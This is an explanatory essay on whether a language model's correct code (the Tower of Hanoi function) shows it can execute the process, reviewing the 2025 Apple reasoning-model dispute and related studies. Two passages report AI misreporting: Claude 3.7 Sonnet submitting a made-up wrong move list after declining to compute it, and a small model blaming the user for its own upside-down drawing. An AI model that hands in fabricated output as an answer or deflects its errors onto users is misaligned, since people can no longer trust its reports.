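# Whether a written program is evidence that a language model can carry out, or did carry out, the process it describes

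## A program, its run, and the Tower of Hanoi dispute

A language model is a computer system that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting the strengths of the connections in a large neural network until it is good at predicting the next token, a word or a fragment of a word, across an enormous body of writing. The model produces an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. Its training text includes a great deal of computer code, so it can write programs as well as prose. People dispute whether a correct program is evidence that the model can carry out, or did carry out, the process the program describes. The best-known round of that dispute concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a nineteenth-century puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks.

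The models at issue were mostly reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them "reasoning systems" and calls the intermediate text, also known as written reasoning, "chains of thought". Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards outputs that meet some standard, which in mathematics and programming can be correctness. Writing the extra text requires more computation each time someone uses the model, but it lets the model break a problem into smaller steps. Observers can also read this text, though it may or may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

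### Programs and processes

A program is a finite text that states how to get from any allowed input to an output. A process, or run, is the sequence of steps that occurs when a person or machine carries out the program on one particular input. Abelson and Sussman (2005) build their 1986 lecture course, *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, around this distinction. They describe a program as a rule for how a process evolves. The rule fixes only what happens at each point, and the overall shape of the run comes from applying it repeatedly. Sussman says people find programming hard because they have to write one general rule and foresee every case it will govern.

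Two programs can look almost alike and generate quite different runs. In the lecture transcript from MIT OpenCourseWare, Sussman gives the example of someone adding 3 and 4 who can only count up and down by one. One way is to take 1 from the left number and add it to the right, so that the problem becomes 2 and 5, then 1 and 6, then 0 and 7, which gives 7. Sussman calls this an iteration. Anyone who walks in halfway through and sees "1 and 6" can finish. The other way, a recursive process, is to work out 2 plus 4 and add 1 to the result later, which in turn means working out 1 plus 4 and adding 1 later, and so on. A person who sees only "1 and 4" cannot finish, because the answer also depends on how many 1s still have to be added. Whoever executes the procedure has to keep that record somewhere outside the visible numbers, "under the table" in Sussman's phrase.

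### The puzzle, its function and its move list

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and N disks of different sizes. The disks start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and puts it on another, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The goal is to move the whole stack to another peg.

Allouche and Shallit (2009), in *The Tower of Hanoi and Finite Automata*, give the usual solution in one sentence's worth of reasoning. To move N + 1 disks, move the N smaller ones to the third peg, move the largest disk to the peg that is now empty, and then move the N smaller ones on top of it. No shortcut exists, since the largest disk cannot travel until every other disk is off it and out of its way. In the programming language Python the solution takes five lines:

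```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
        print("disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)
```

The function is recursive because its body contains two calls to itself, each for a stack one disk shorter and with the pegs in different roles. For a stack of zero disks, it does nothing.

For three disks, with the pegs numbered 0, 1 and 2, the run begins with a call to move three disks from peg 0 to peg 2. That call cannot print anything yet. It first needs two disks on peg 1, which first needs one disk on peg 2, and only there does the first move appear. Two larger calls are by then waiting for their turn. The complete run prints seven moves:

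| Move | Disk | From | To | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3, 2 | empty | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | empty |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | empty | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | empty | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | empty | empty | 3, 2, 1 |

Moves 1 to 3 shift the two smaller disks out of the way, move 4 carries the largest, and moves 5 to 7 put the smaller two back on top.

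The length of the list follows from the same structure. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then M(N + 1) = 2M(N) + 1, because the smaller stack moves twice and the largest disk once. With M(0) = 0, this gives M(N) = 2^N − 1, which is also the minimum. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767. Each added disk roughly doubles the list, while the function stays five lines long.

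There are other ways to produce the same list. Allouche and Shallit also describe a rule that an earlier source credits to Raoul Olive. On every odd move, the smallest disk shifts one peg along, always in the same circular direction. On every even move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The table above follows this rule (the smallest disk goes from 0 to 2, to 1, to 0, to 2), and a person using it needs only to look at the pegs, not to keep a list of pending tasks. Any single move can also be worked out from its number in binary, without looking at the pegs. One of the tests in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes such a binary rule in the prompt for a ten-disk puzzle and requires the first 30 moves, without the use of code. The recursive function, Olive's rule and the binary rule all produce the same moves in the same order.

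### The dispute of June 2025

In June 2025, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles. They wanted to raise the difficulty step by step while keeping the logic the same. They distrusted the standard mathematics benchmarks because the questions may have leaked into training data and only the final answer is scored. Of the four puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi drew by far the most argument.

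Their prompt gave the rules, showed the seven moves for three disks as an example, and asked for the complete list of moves as triples of disk, starting peg and destination peg. A simulator then played the list move by move. An attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal, but the list did not have to be the shortest possible. The researchers analysed 25 samples per model at each size, kept only those in the requested format, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output for the Claude and DeepSeek models. The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. These models date from early 2025 or just before, so the sizes at which they failed don't show the limits of late-2026 models.

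Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning was close to perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks but collapsed at nine. Written reasoning only delayed failure, and with enough disks every model in the study solved none or almost none of the puzzles. Putting the recursive algorithm in the prompt did not help. Close to the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got larger, although most models had plenty of their allowance left. The researchers concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

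This scoring is severe because a list with 254 good moves and one illegal move earns the same zero as gibberish. The collapse therefore shows a failure to produce the complete and correct list the researchers asked for, but it does not by itself show how the errors arose.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, a blog post of 15 June, Willison (2025) linked to a rebuttal of seven replies to the paper. To Willison, the study seemed like a more thorough version of earlier trick questions that expose failings in language models. The reply most relevant to how programs relate to processes was that the same models easily write a function that solves the puzzle. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that this ability shows they understand the solution, and reported high accuracy in a small preliminary test that asked for a function instead of the list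 of moves. Lawsen also estimated that the list takes about ten tokens per move. At that rate, eight disks need some 2,550 tokens and fifteen need about 328,000, five times the limit in the Apple experiments. The revised version of the Apple paper stops at twelve disks, whose list of moves would fit within that limit.

### Four claims that a program might support

Both camps could accept the same observations, a correct function and a failed list, and still draw opposite conclusions about whether the models reason. Part of the trouble is that "the model can solve the Tower of Hanoi" runs together several claims that need different evidence:

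1. The model knows the procedure.
2. It can execute the procedure unaided.
3. It did execute the procedure on this occasion.
4. Its internal computation has the form that the program describes.

Claim (1) is the most closely related to the written function. Someone who knows the procedure can state it correctly for any number of disks, and can probably also restate it with the pegs renamed or spot the mistake in a faulty version. A correct function is some evidence of this knowledge. But this function is short and famous, and Shojaee and colleagues think standard implementations of it were probably in the training data. If so, a model might reproduce the text while understanding little of what it does.

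Claim (2) is incomplete unless it states the number of disks, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet could execute the procedure, or one with the same result, for five disks but not reliably for ten. "Unaided" means that no computer runs the code for the model, though the model may write down any number of steps.

Claim (3) is about what happened. When a model is asked for a function and writes one, its answer doesn't work through any of the moves. If a computer then runs the code, the computer carries out the process, not the model. A correct final answer is also weak evidence for (3), because many answers can be found without a run. A model that gives 1,023 as the number of moves for ten disks may have used the formula, and the statement of the puzzle already gives the final position.

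Claim (4) goes further than the other three. If a model correctly lists all 255 moves for eight disks, the network may have computed each move by something like Olive's rule, by the binary rule, or by continuing a pattern familiar from training, and the list would be the same. A recursive process in Sussman's sense needs a record of the tasks still pending. To show that a model keeps one, a researcher would have to look inside the network or find a case where the candidate procedures would produce different behaviour.

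With people, too, some of these claims can be true while others are false. In the 1986 lecture, Sussman writes the recursive procedure for the class and then sets out to list the fifteen moves for four disks. "I have my little crib sheet here otherwise I get confused", he explains. He mixes up the pegs while tracing the first call, and a student corrects him. Near the end a student interrupts again and he corrects himself. He also mentions that the moves "all got worked out beforehand". Claim (1) is certainly true of Sussman. Claim (2), for four disks in front of an audience and without the sheet, is doubtful by his own account. Claim (3) is largely false of that afternoon, since he was mostly reading out the result of an earlier run. None of this suggests that he did not understand recursion, but our confidence that he did rests on much more than the few lines he had just written. People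 disagree about whether there is such further evidence for a language model.

Lawsen and other critics of the Apple study hold that a correct general function is itself evidence of reasoning, and that writing out the moves adds length but hardly any thought. Shojaee and colleagues hold that the evidence has to come from steps the model works through itself, because a well-known program, or the output of a computer that runs it, reveals little about whether the model can follow the logic. A third view is that knowing a procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities, so a model may know a procedure fully and still fail to carry it out, and a test of one ability does not show whether the model has the other.

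## The case that a correct program shows reasoning

The view that a correct function is itself evidence of reasoning rests on one small experiment by Lawsen and several arguments that don't depend on it.

### Lawsen's test and its history

Lawsen told four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5) to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The answer was to be a function in Lua, a small programming language: "Output a Lua function that prints the solution when called." Lawsen reported "very high accuracy" across the models, in under 5,000 tokens, and judged that the functions correctly implemented the recursive algorithm. Lawsen also acknowledged in a footnote that the budget was too small to run enough trials for a strong statistical sample.

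The comment does not give the number of trials or a success rate. Lawsen says the four models are the ones Apple tested, but only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in the Apple study, so it is the only model for which the two papers provide both a failed list and a working function.

The comment began as a joke. It names two authors, Lawsen and "C. Opus", which is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. In a later account, which Kellogg (2025) quoted on the social network Bluesky, Lawsen described intending "obvious satire", then hearing from a researcher who regularly had to review conference submissions of about that quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up", Lawsen wrote. According to the AI news site The Decoder, Lawsen called the comment a joke filled with errors and found its spread "kind of scary".

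Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called Lawsen's comment an "error-ridden joke" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* and pointed to several mathematical mistakes. The criticism is fair. The version dated 10 June uses a formula in which the length of the required answer grows with the square of the number of moves. By that formula, the eight-disk puzzle would take about 325,000 tokens, well over DeepSeek-R1's limit of 64,000, yet the model solved it in 18.2% of its attempts. Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, largely agreed with Lawsen about the Apple study but found the comment "quite sloppy" and thought it overstated the computational difficulty of two of Apple's other puzzles.

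None of these mistakes concerns the functions. Lawsen meant the text as a joke, not as research, so its unspecified "very high accuracy" deserves little weight. But the basic observation doesn't depend on Lawsen, since Chan also reports that leading models can write the algorithm in Python. Even Marcus, whose rebuttal of seven replies Willison linked to, accepts that the systems can solve the puzzles with code "in some cases".

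### A function covers every size

A list of 255 moves solves the puzzle only for eight disks, and someone who has memorised it may not know how to solve it for nine. The five-line function is correct for any number of disks, because it is correct for zero disks and, if it is correct for n disks, it is correct for n + 1. Anyone who can write such a function seems to understand what the solutions for all sizes have in common, and writing out a single list would not show that understanding. This is an argument for claim (1), that the model knows the procedure.

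Lawsen's prompt mentioned only 15 disks, so a function that worked only for 15 would have passed. The answers' recursive form makes them general. Researchers can also test generality directly by running a program on many cases. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026), models write programs for combinatorial problems, where the task is to find an arrangement that meets a set of constraints. The researchers check that each program gives a valid output on a small case and later run it on every case of the problem.

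In one version of that test, the model has to design the algorithm. In another, it only has to state the conditions a solution must satisfy, and existing software searches for one. Both versions can produce a correct and fully general program, but a program from the second is evidence that the model can specify what counts as a solution, not that it can devise a way to find one. The support for claim (1) therefore depends on the kind of program the model wrote as well as how many cases it covers.

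An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly describes a model that wrote a general program for the Tower of Hanoi but seemed to understand the puzzle incompletely. The model was Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model small enough to run on a laptop, and its Python program solved the puzzle perfectly. When the essayist asked for an animation, the model wrote another program that made the right moves but drew the towers upside down, with large disks on top of small ones. When the essayist pointed this out, the model reasoned for a long time and replied that the user must be looking at the picture the wrong way. This is one anecdote about a small model, and the mistake was in the drawing, not the recursion. Still, a person who knew the puzzle well would have recognised the fault once someone mentioned it.

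### Finding the procedure and following it

Lawsen also argues that a problem with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. The hard part of the Tower of Hanoi is finding the recursion. After that, each move needs only what Lawsen calls a "trivial O(1) decision process", where O(1) means that the amount of work stays the same however large the problem gets. For example, a player who follows Olive's rule never has to search for the next move.

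In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The solutions are much shorter than Hanoi's, but a solver has several options at each crossing, and many of them don't lead to a solution. Lawsen thinks this explains why a model can make more than 100 correct Hanoi moves but fail within five moves on River Crossing.

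Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, which repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first removed the River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, a flaw in the Apple study that Lawsen had correctly identified. The model then reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, the solver only has to find one pattern, in which two pairs cross and one comes back, and then repeat it.

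Shojaee and colleagues at Apple accept Lawsen's premise. They write that devising a solution should take much more computation than executing a given algorithm, so they find it striking that the models did no better with the algorithm in the prompt. According to Chan, the models already knew the algorithm, so the prompt added nothing new, and their difficulty was in executing it by hand for hundreds or thousands of steps. Shojaee and colleagues replied with results from Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers that they consider less familiar. Supplying the algorithm did not help there either. Perhaps the models knew that algorithm too, or perhaps they would have failed to execute it whether they knew it or not. Both possibilities count against claim (2), that the model can execute the procedure unaided, but not against claim (1).

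A more serious objection is that the model may have recalled the recursion from its training data instead of finding it. The mathbabe blog post *we should not describe lrms as thinking* (2025) denies that the model ever has an "aha" moment when it understands the thousands of explanations of the puzzle in that data. The post contrasts this with the writer's 16-year-old son, who took about a minute to get his bearings. I think the objection succeeds for a puzzle this famous. If the model recalled the recursion, the difficulty of finding it is evidence only about the person who found it first.

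The argument from discovery is strongest when a model has to work out the program itself. Shojaee and colleagues come close to granting this when they write that tools become valuable once the code for a problem is unknown and someone has to develop it.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, tested something closer to that case. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini, a Python interpreter and asked them to solve River Crossing. Both models succeeded with two to five pairs, typically by writing a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one crossing, then in two, and so on until it reaches the goal. Writing such a program takes little insight into the puzzle, since the programmer only has to encode the rules and apply a standard method. The program is also correct in principle for any number of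 pairs, but it may take far too long to run when there are many.

With 20 pairs and a boat for four, exhaustive search was no longer practical, so the models needed a better method. GPT-4o wrote a plausible but wrong one, ran it and did not detect that the result was invalid. o4-mini's first method was also wrong, but the model simulated it, detected the failure and replaced it with one that worked. This is better evidence of reasoning than a correct Hanoi function, because the model had to reject its own mistake. But the evidence comes from only a handful of case studies, and feedback from the interpreter helped make the correction possible.

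Larger tests with code don't isolate the writing of the program either. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave models tools for the Apple puzzles and found that reasoning models then outperformed non-reasoning ones across a range of difficulties. A computer ran the code, so this result is evidence about the models' programs, not about claim (2). None of these studies both repeats Lawsen's request for a function alone and states the number of trials.

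Claim (2) follows from a correct function only if anything that can decide each move correctly can also make all the moves in a row. That is roughly true of a computer, but not of anything that makes occasional mistakes, because the mistakes add up over a long list of moves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues provide a rough test of the premise. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached, and ran ten trials at each size from three disks to ten. The model began to fail at around eight disks, although Gemini 2.5 is on Lawsen's list of models that wrote the function. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on. In most of those trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without finishing. A player following the recursion or Olive's rule would never do that, so the copies weren't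 using the procedure, even if they knew it.

### What a competent person would do

The O'Reilly essayist has known the algorithm for some fifty years but expects to "get lost somewhere between the beginning and end" of a 32,767-move list. The essayist would have a program print the moves instead of writing them out. Chan would do the same for the 1,023 moves for ten disks ("I'd write a script instead") and adds that, by the Apple paper's logic, this choice would show a lack of generalizable reasoning.

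This is a good argument against treating a failed list as proof of ignorance. By that standard, most competent programmers would be ignorant of a procedure they can explain. But anyone who uses the argument to defend claim (1) must give up claim (2) for long lists, for both people and models. Marcus objects that we built computers to do repetitive calculation without errors, so human weakness is no excuse for a machine. That is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but it has no bearing on whether a model that writes the function knows the procedure.

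Chan also concludes, beyond the four claims, that noticing a program would be better than working by hand, and then writing one, is a mark of general intelligence. Lawsen's test can't support this, because the prompt required a function, so the models didn't decide for themselves to write one.

Chan's own reproduction of the Apple experiment is more relevant. From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that working out the list of moves manually would take too many tokens, and it gave the correct algorithm. It then supplied a list in the requested format anyway, without reasoning about it, and the list was wrong. Chan thinks the model showed good judgement in deciding not to work through thousands of error-prone steps. I agree about that decision, but a sensible person who had just declined to work out the moves would not hand in a made-up list.

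### Answers that stop early

A related complaint is about scoring. Lawsen cites a replication in which a model broke off with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Giving that answer zero measures whether the model will write at length, and is weak evidence of whether it could have continued. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* that not doing something in a particular test is often evidence of inability but doesn't establish it. Mowshowitz also quotes Colin Fraser, who takes the opposing view and considers it enough that the researchers gave the model the instructions and told it to do the steps, and it did not do them.

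The complaint about scoring doesn't support any of the four claims. It only removes some evidence against claim (2), and only for answers that really were abbreviated. An answer that was merely abbreviated would have no wrong moves in the part it gives. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. They had also discarded answers that were not in the requested format, which should have removed at least the outright refusals. Some of the failures may still have come from models that had stopped trying to solve the puzzle, as Chan observed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but abbreviation doesn't explain a wrong move at move 40.

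## The case that only worked steps show reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues answered the argument from code in an appendix to their revised paper, under the question "Why not use tools for solving these puzzles?" They wanted to know whether models can understand a problem, explore possible solutions and execute logical steps, not just whether they can reach the right answer. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so they thought they would learn nothing about those abilities by letting a model use one. They compared the model to a student who objects to doing integrals by hand in an exam because software gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands integration.

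Part of this reply doesn't apply to Lawsen's test, because the appendix is about tool use, where a model sends code to a computer and gets the result back. Lawsen asked only for a function. A student who writes a program that integrates has shown much more than one who types an integral into existing software. The reply therefore counts against Lawsen's test only if the models recalled the function from their training data.

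### What the steps add

Worked steps have some advantages as evidence that don't depend on the exam analogy. A model can memorise a five-line function, but is less likely to have memorised a list of 255 moves. Steps also let an observer see where an attempt goes wrong, which a finished function does not. Shojaee and colleagues used their simulator to check the candidate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning as well as its final answers. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. On harder puzzles, it found the correct solution late, after many wrong ones, and beyond the point where its accuracy collapsed, it found none.

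In the most important experiment for this view, putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help the models. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, concedes that many people also fail with eight disks, and quotes a reply from Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple study's two lead authors. Mirzadeh says the argument was never that people have no limits. Mirzadeh cites the models' failure to follow a supplied algorithm, along with their written reasoning, and concludes that "their process is not logical and intelligent". Marcus adds that people often fail for lack of memory, and that a machine with gigabytes of memory does not have that excuse. Those gigabytes mostly hold the network's connection strengths, not notes on the current puzzle, but a reasoning model can write down the position of the disks after every move and reread it, so comparing it with a person working from memory is still too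 generous to the model.

Shojaee and colleagues also think that success depends on how familiar a puzzle is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of five-disk Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Lawsen attributed this to River Crossing offering more choices at each step. Shojaee and colleagues reply that an 11-move crossing still has far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move Hanoi solution, and suggest that models have seen few large River Crossing puzzles in training. If they are right, a correct function for Hanoi, the most famous of the four puzzles, is especially weak evidence of reasoning. However, the size of the search space matters only if the model isn't using a rule to solve Hanoi.

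### Retrieving code and understanding the puzzle

In the rebuttal of seven replies that Willison linked to, Marcus uses the same exam analogy and argues that a model may be able to "download the right code" without understanding the puzzle, but that the code then helps less when the problem is new or the circumstances keep changing. He thinks the Apple study is about how models explore solutions unaided, not how well they can use existing code. He also counts success with code as a win for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, because the models couldn't solve the puzzles reliably without code.

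The distinction is a good one, but it doesn't favour worked steps over programs. A tester who suspects that a model retrieved its function can change the puzzle and ask for a new function. Tests for recalled code do this without requiring the model to list moves. A model could also have retrieved the move list for a small number of disks. Marcus himself warns that success with four disks may "seduce" people into thinking a model has found a general solution. Worked steps and programs are both better evidence when the case is unfamiliar.

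### Correct explanations and wrong answers

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) gives examples of models that explain a procedure correctly but fail to apply it. When Zhang asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger. Its stated reason was that 90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place, which supports the opposite answer. It also calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. GPT-4o also answered that 9.11 is larger and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models could explain that to compare decimals, you align the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude used 9.90 and 9.11 as its worked example and compared them correctly.

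Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", after patients who can describe an action but can't perform it. A program also states a procedure, so the examples give reason to doubt that a model that knows a procedure (claim 1) can therefore execute it unaided (claim 2). But Claude compared the two numbers correctly as part of its explanation, so the examples show that its success depended on how the question came up, not that it couldn't compare them.

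Zhang's explanation is that training on next-token prediction does not tie the description of a procedure to its use. The model learns to predict both an account of how to multiply and the line "23 × 17 = 391" as text. Zhang argues that nothing in this objective makes the model use the account when it produces the line.

To support this, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms (as instructions, as equations and as sentences that state the result) and compared how LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, represented them internally. The instructions clustered well away from the other two forms. This is weak evidence, because any model that can tell instructions from equations will represent them differently. The separation doesn't show that what a model learns from one kind of text has no effect on how it handles the other.

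*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers generated new short Python functions that do arithmetic on whole numbers, so no model could have seen them before. They trained models on the text of some of these functions, then asked what the functions would return for particular inputs, without showing the code again. Models trained on the text alone had little or no ability to answer. But when the researchers added an earlier stage of training that paired other functions with examples of their runs, the model Qwen3-14B gave the right output 37% of the time for functions whose runs it had never seen.

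Zhang is therefore right that reading a program doesn't by itself teach a model to run it, but wrong that training to predict text can't connect the two. Both training stages used the ordinary next-token objective, and the models learned the connection from the mixture of examples. The connection was still unreliable. The models did better when the program was in the prompt, and also when they wrote out intermediate steps instead of answering at once.

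### Whether the architecture makes execution impossible

Zhang also claims that the design of these networks makes reliable execution impossible, even with larger models and better training. Zhang thinks the network's feed-forward layers must produce the result of a calculation. Each of these layers computes a piecewise linear function, whose graph consists of flat pieces. The graph of x × y is curved, so no piecewise linear function can equal x × y for all numbers.

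This theorem is correct but proves much less than Zhang needs. It covers unbounded inputs and exact products, whereas a language model receives inputs of limited length and only has to make the right digit more probable than the other nine. It also doesn't apply to the example that opens the paper. A network needs only the sign of the difference to compare 9.9 with 9.11, and subtraction is linear.

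Zhang also cites complexity theory, but wrongly places multiplication outside TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. It is a standard result that whole-number multiplication is in TC⁰. This doesn't mean a model will learn to multiply, but it removes this argument that it can't.

Zhang's analysis excludes tools and written reasoning, so it doesn't cover most of the models in the Apple dispute. Zhang also acknowledges a proof that intermediate steps let a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, solve problems it couldn't solve in one pass. Zhang's own multiplication experiment shows how much the steps can matter. In one condition the models had to give the product directly, and in the other a prompt led them through the calculation place by place. The guided condition had about 20 problems at each length.

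| Model | 5 digits, direct | 5 digits, guided | 10 digits, direct | 10 digits, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With five digits, the guided steps raised Claude's accuracy from 10.5% to 100%, which would be hard to explain if instructions had no influence on execution. With ten digits, Claude and Gemini still got at least 95% of the steps right but got the final addition wrong every time. Zhang reasonably takes this as confirmation that execution is unreliable even with a perfect plan. But a model that succeeds at five digits and fails at ten has a limited range, and an impossibility proof doesn't explain where the limit falls.

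The decimal error is also narrower than Zhang suggests. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) tested how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, compares 9.8 with 9.11. The model was wrong every time when the question was laid out as "Q:" and "A:", and right every time with a plainer layout. Sandoval then copied the output of one layer's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, from a correct run into a failing one, and the answer became correct. Copying in the other direction made a correct answer wrong. The network that failed could evidently make the comparison.

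Sandoval tried only five pairs of numbers. Three of them never produced the error, and the repair failed on another, 10.9 against 10.11. The finding still refutes the idea that the architecture rules out this comparison. It also gives Zhang's side some support, because anyone really comparing digits from left to right wouldn't change their answer when the layout changed.

Evidence on later models supports the gap that Zhang observed but not the explanation. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested 2025 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on adding two numbers and writing only the answer, without any working. Most already made a noticeable number of mistakes with 20-digit numbers, although all of them can presumably explain column addition.

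Ni's August 2026 survey, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, still lists the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 among the frequent errors of leading models, but the sources it cites for this date from 2023 and 2024. Ni classifies the error as a failure to represent the numbers properly, not to carry out a procedure. On that reading, the model may be comparing correctly but treating 9.11 as something like a version number.

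Another of Zhang's examples is a puzzle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother. The answer is five, including Alice. Zhang cites the failure of GPT-4 and other models on this puzzle as a sign of the same architectural limits, but reports later in the paper that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, solve it. These models use the same basic architecture, so the architecture can't have been the obstacle.

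### The Chinese room

Shojaee and colleagues also argue against tools by citing the Chinese room, which they write shows that someone can use tools effectively without any real comprehension of the problem. The philosopher John Searle introduced this thought experiment in 1980, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle imagines being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook and passes back the characters listed as the reply. The rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's, but Searle understands neither the questions nor the answers.

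Searle argued that running the right program can't be enough for a computer to understand something. In the thought experiment, he does everything a computer would do when it runs the program, and still doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle's argument is a problem for anyone who treats worked steps as proof of understanding. The man in the room carries out every step correctly, without handing any work to a tool, and still does not understand Chinese. The closest test in the Apple study put the algorithm in the prompt, so the model only needed to follow it. If a model had passed that test with a perfect list of moves, Searle's argument would have implied that the list did not prove understanding. Ni makes the similar point that a model could execute an arithmetic algorithm correctly while treating the numbers as opaque symbols.

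One objection to Searle was that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system (the man, the rulebook and the characters) understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. If that reply is right, executing a program unaided is no better proof of understanding than executing it with a book or a computer.

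Shojaee and colleagues could answer that execution is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, so failure would count against a model even though success would not prove understanding. This position is consistent, but the Chinese room does not support it, because the man in the room never fails. People who understand the recursion but lose their place in a long list are evidence against it.

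The thought experiment may favor Lawsen. Whoever wrote the rulebook presumably understood Chinese, and a model that writes a correct function is more like that person than like the man who follows the rules. But someone who merely copied the rulebook would understand none of it, so we would still need to know whether the model recalled its program.

### When an exam by hand is informative

The exam analogy is more useful than the Chinese room because it is about evidence. A student who can integrate an unfamiliar function by hand can usually also explain why the method works and adapt it to a slightly different problem. Because these skills tend to go together in people, the exam is evidence of understanding, even though students can drill the rules without knowing what an integral is.

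Whether the ability to explain a procedure goes together with the ability to execute it in language models is an empirical question, and the exam analogy assumes that it does. Zhang, whose examples seem to support the demand for worked steps, explicitly rejects this assumption. Zhang writes that people who can explain a procedure fluently can usually execute it, while language models can often do the first without the second. If so, a good explanation is poor evidence that a model can execute a procedure. Failed execution is also poor evidence that the model doesn't understand the procedure, but Marcus and the Apple researchers need to infer a lack of understanding from failed execution.

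There are reasons to expect models to combine skills differently from people. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers trained to compare four-digit numbers improved at the same time on easy comparisons, such as 7291 against 4813, and close ones, such as 6183 against 6189. A person looks at the first digit and moves on to the next only if there is a tie, so one might expect a learner to master the easy comparisons first. The result is narrow, but it shows that a model's success on one kind of problem doesn't have to mean it learned the way a person would.

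Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that code is easy to learn from because its rules are strict, its errors are easy to locate and its parts recur in many programs. Students normally work through small examples before writing a general program, but models learn from an enormous number of finished programs and could become much better at writing them than at running them. Zhao doesn't draw this conclusion, but it would explain why a test that works for students could mislead us about models.

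Shojaee and colleagues question whether a model can be expected to write complex code or coordinate several tools if it can't reliably perform sequential steps on its own. The prediction this implies fails for simple tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write the Hanoi function but not the long list of moves. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on long sums when it worked alone but not when it could run code. The few errors that remained with code came from not using the tool or from miscopying its answer. Neither case involves complex code, so the prediction could still hold for larger projects.

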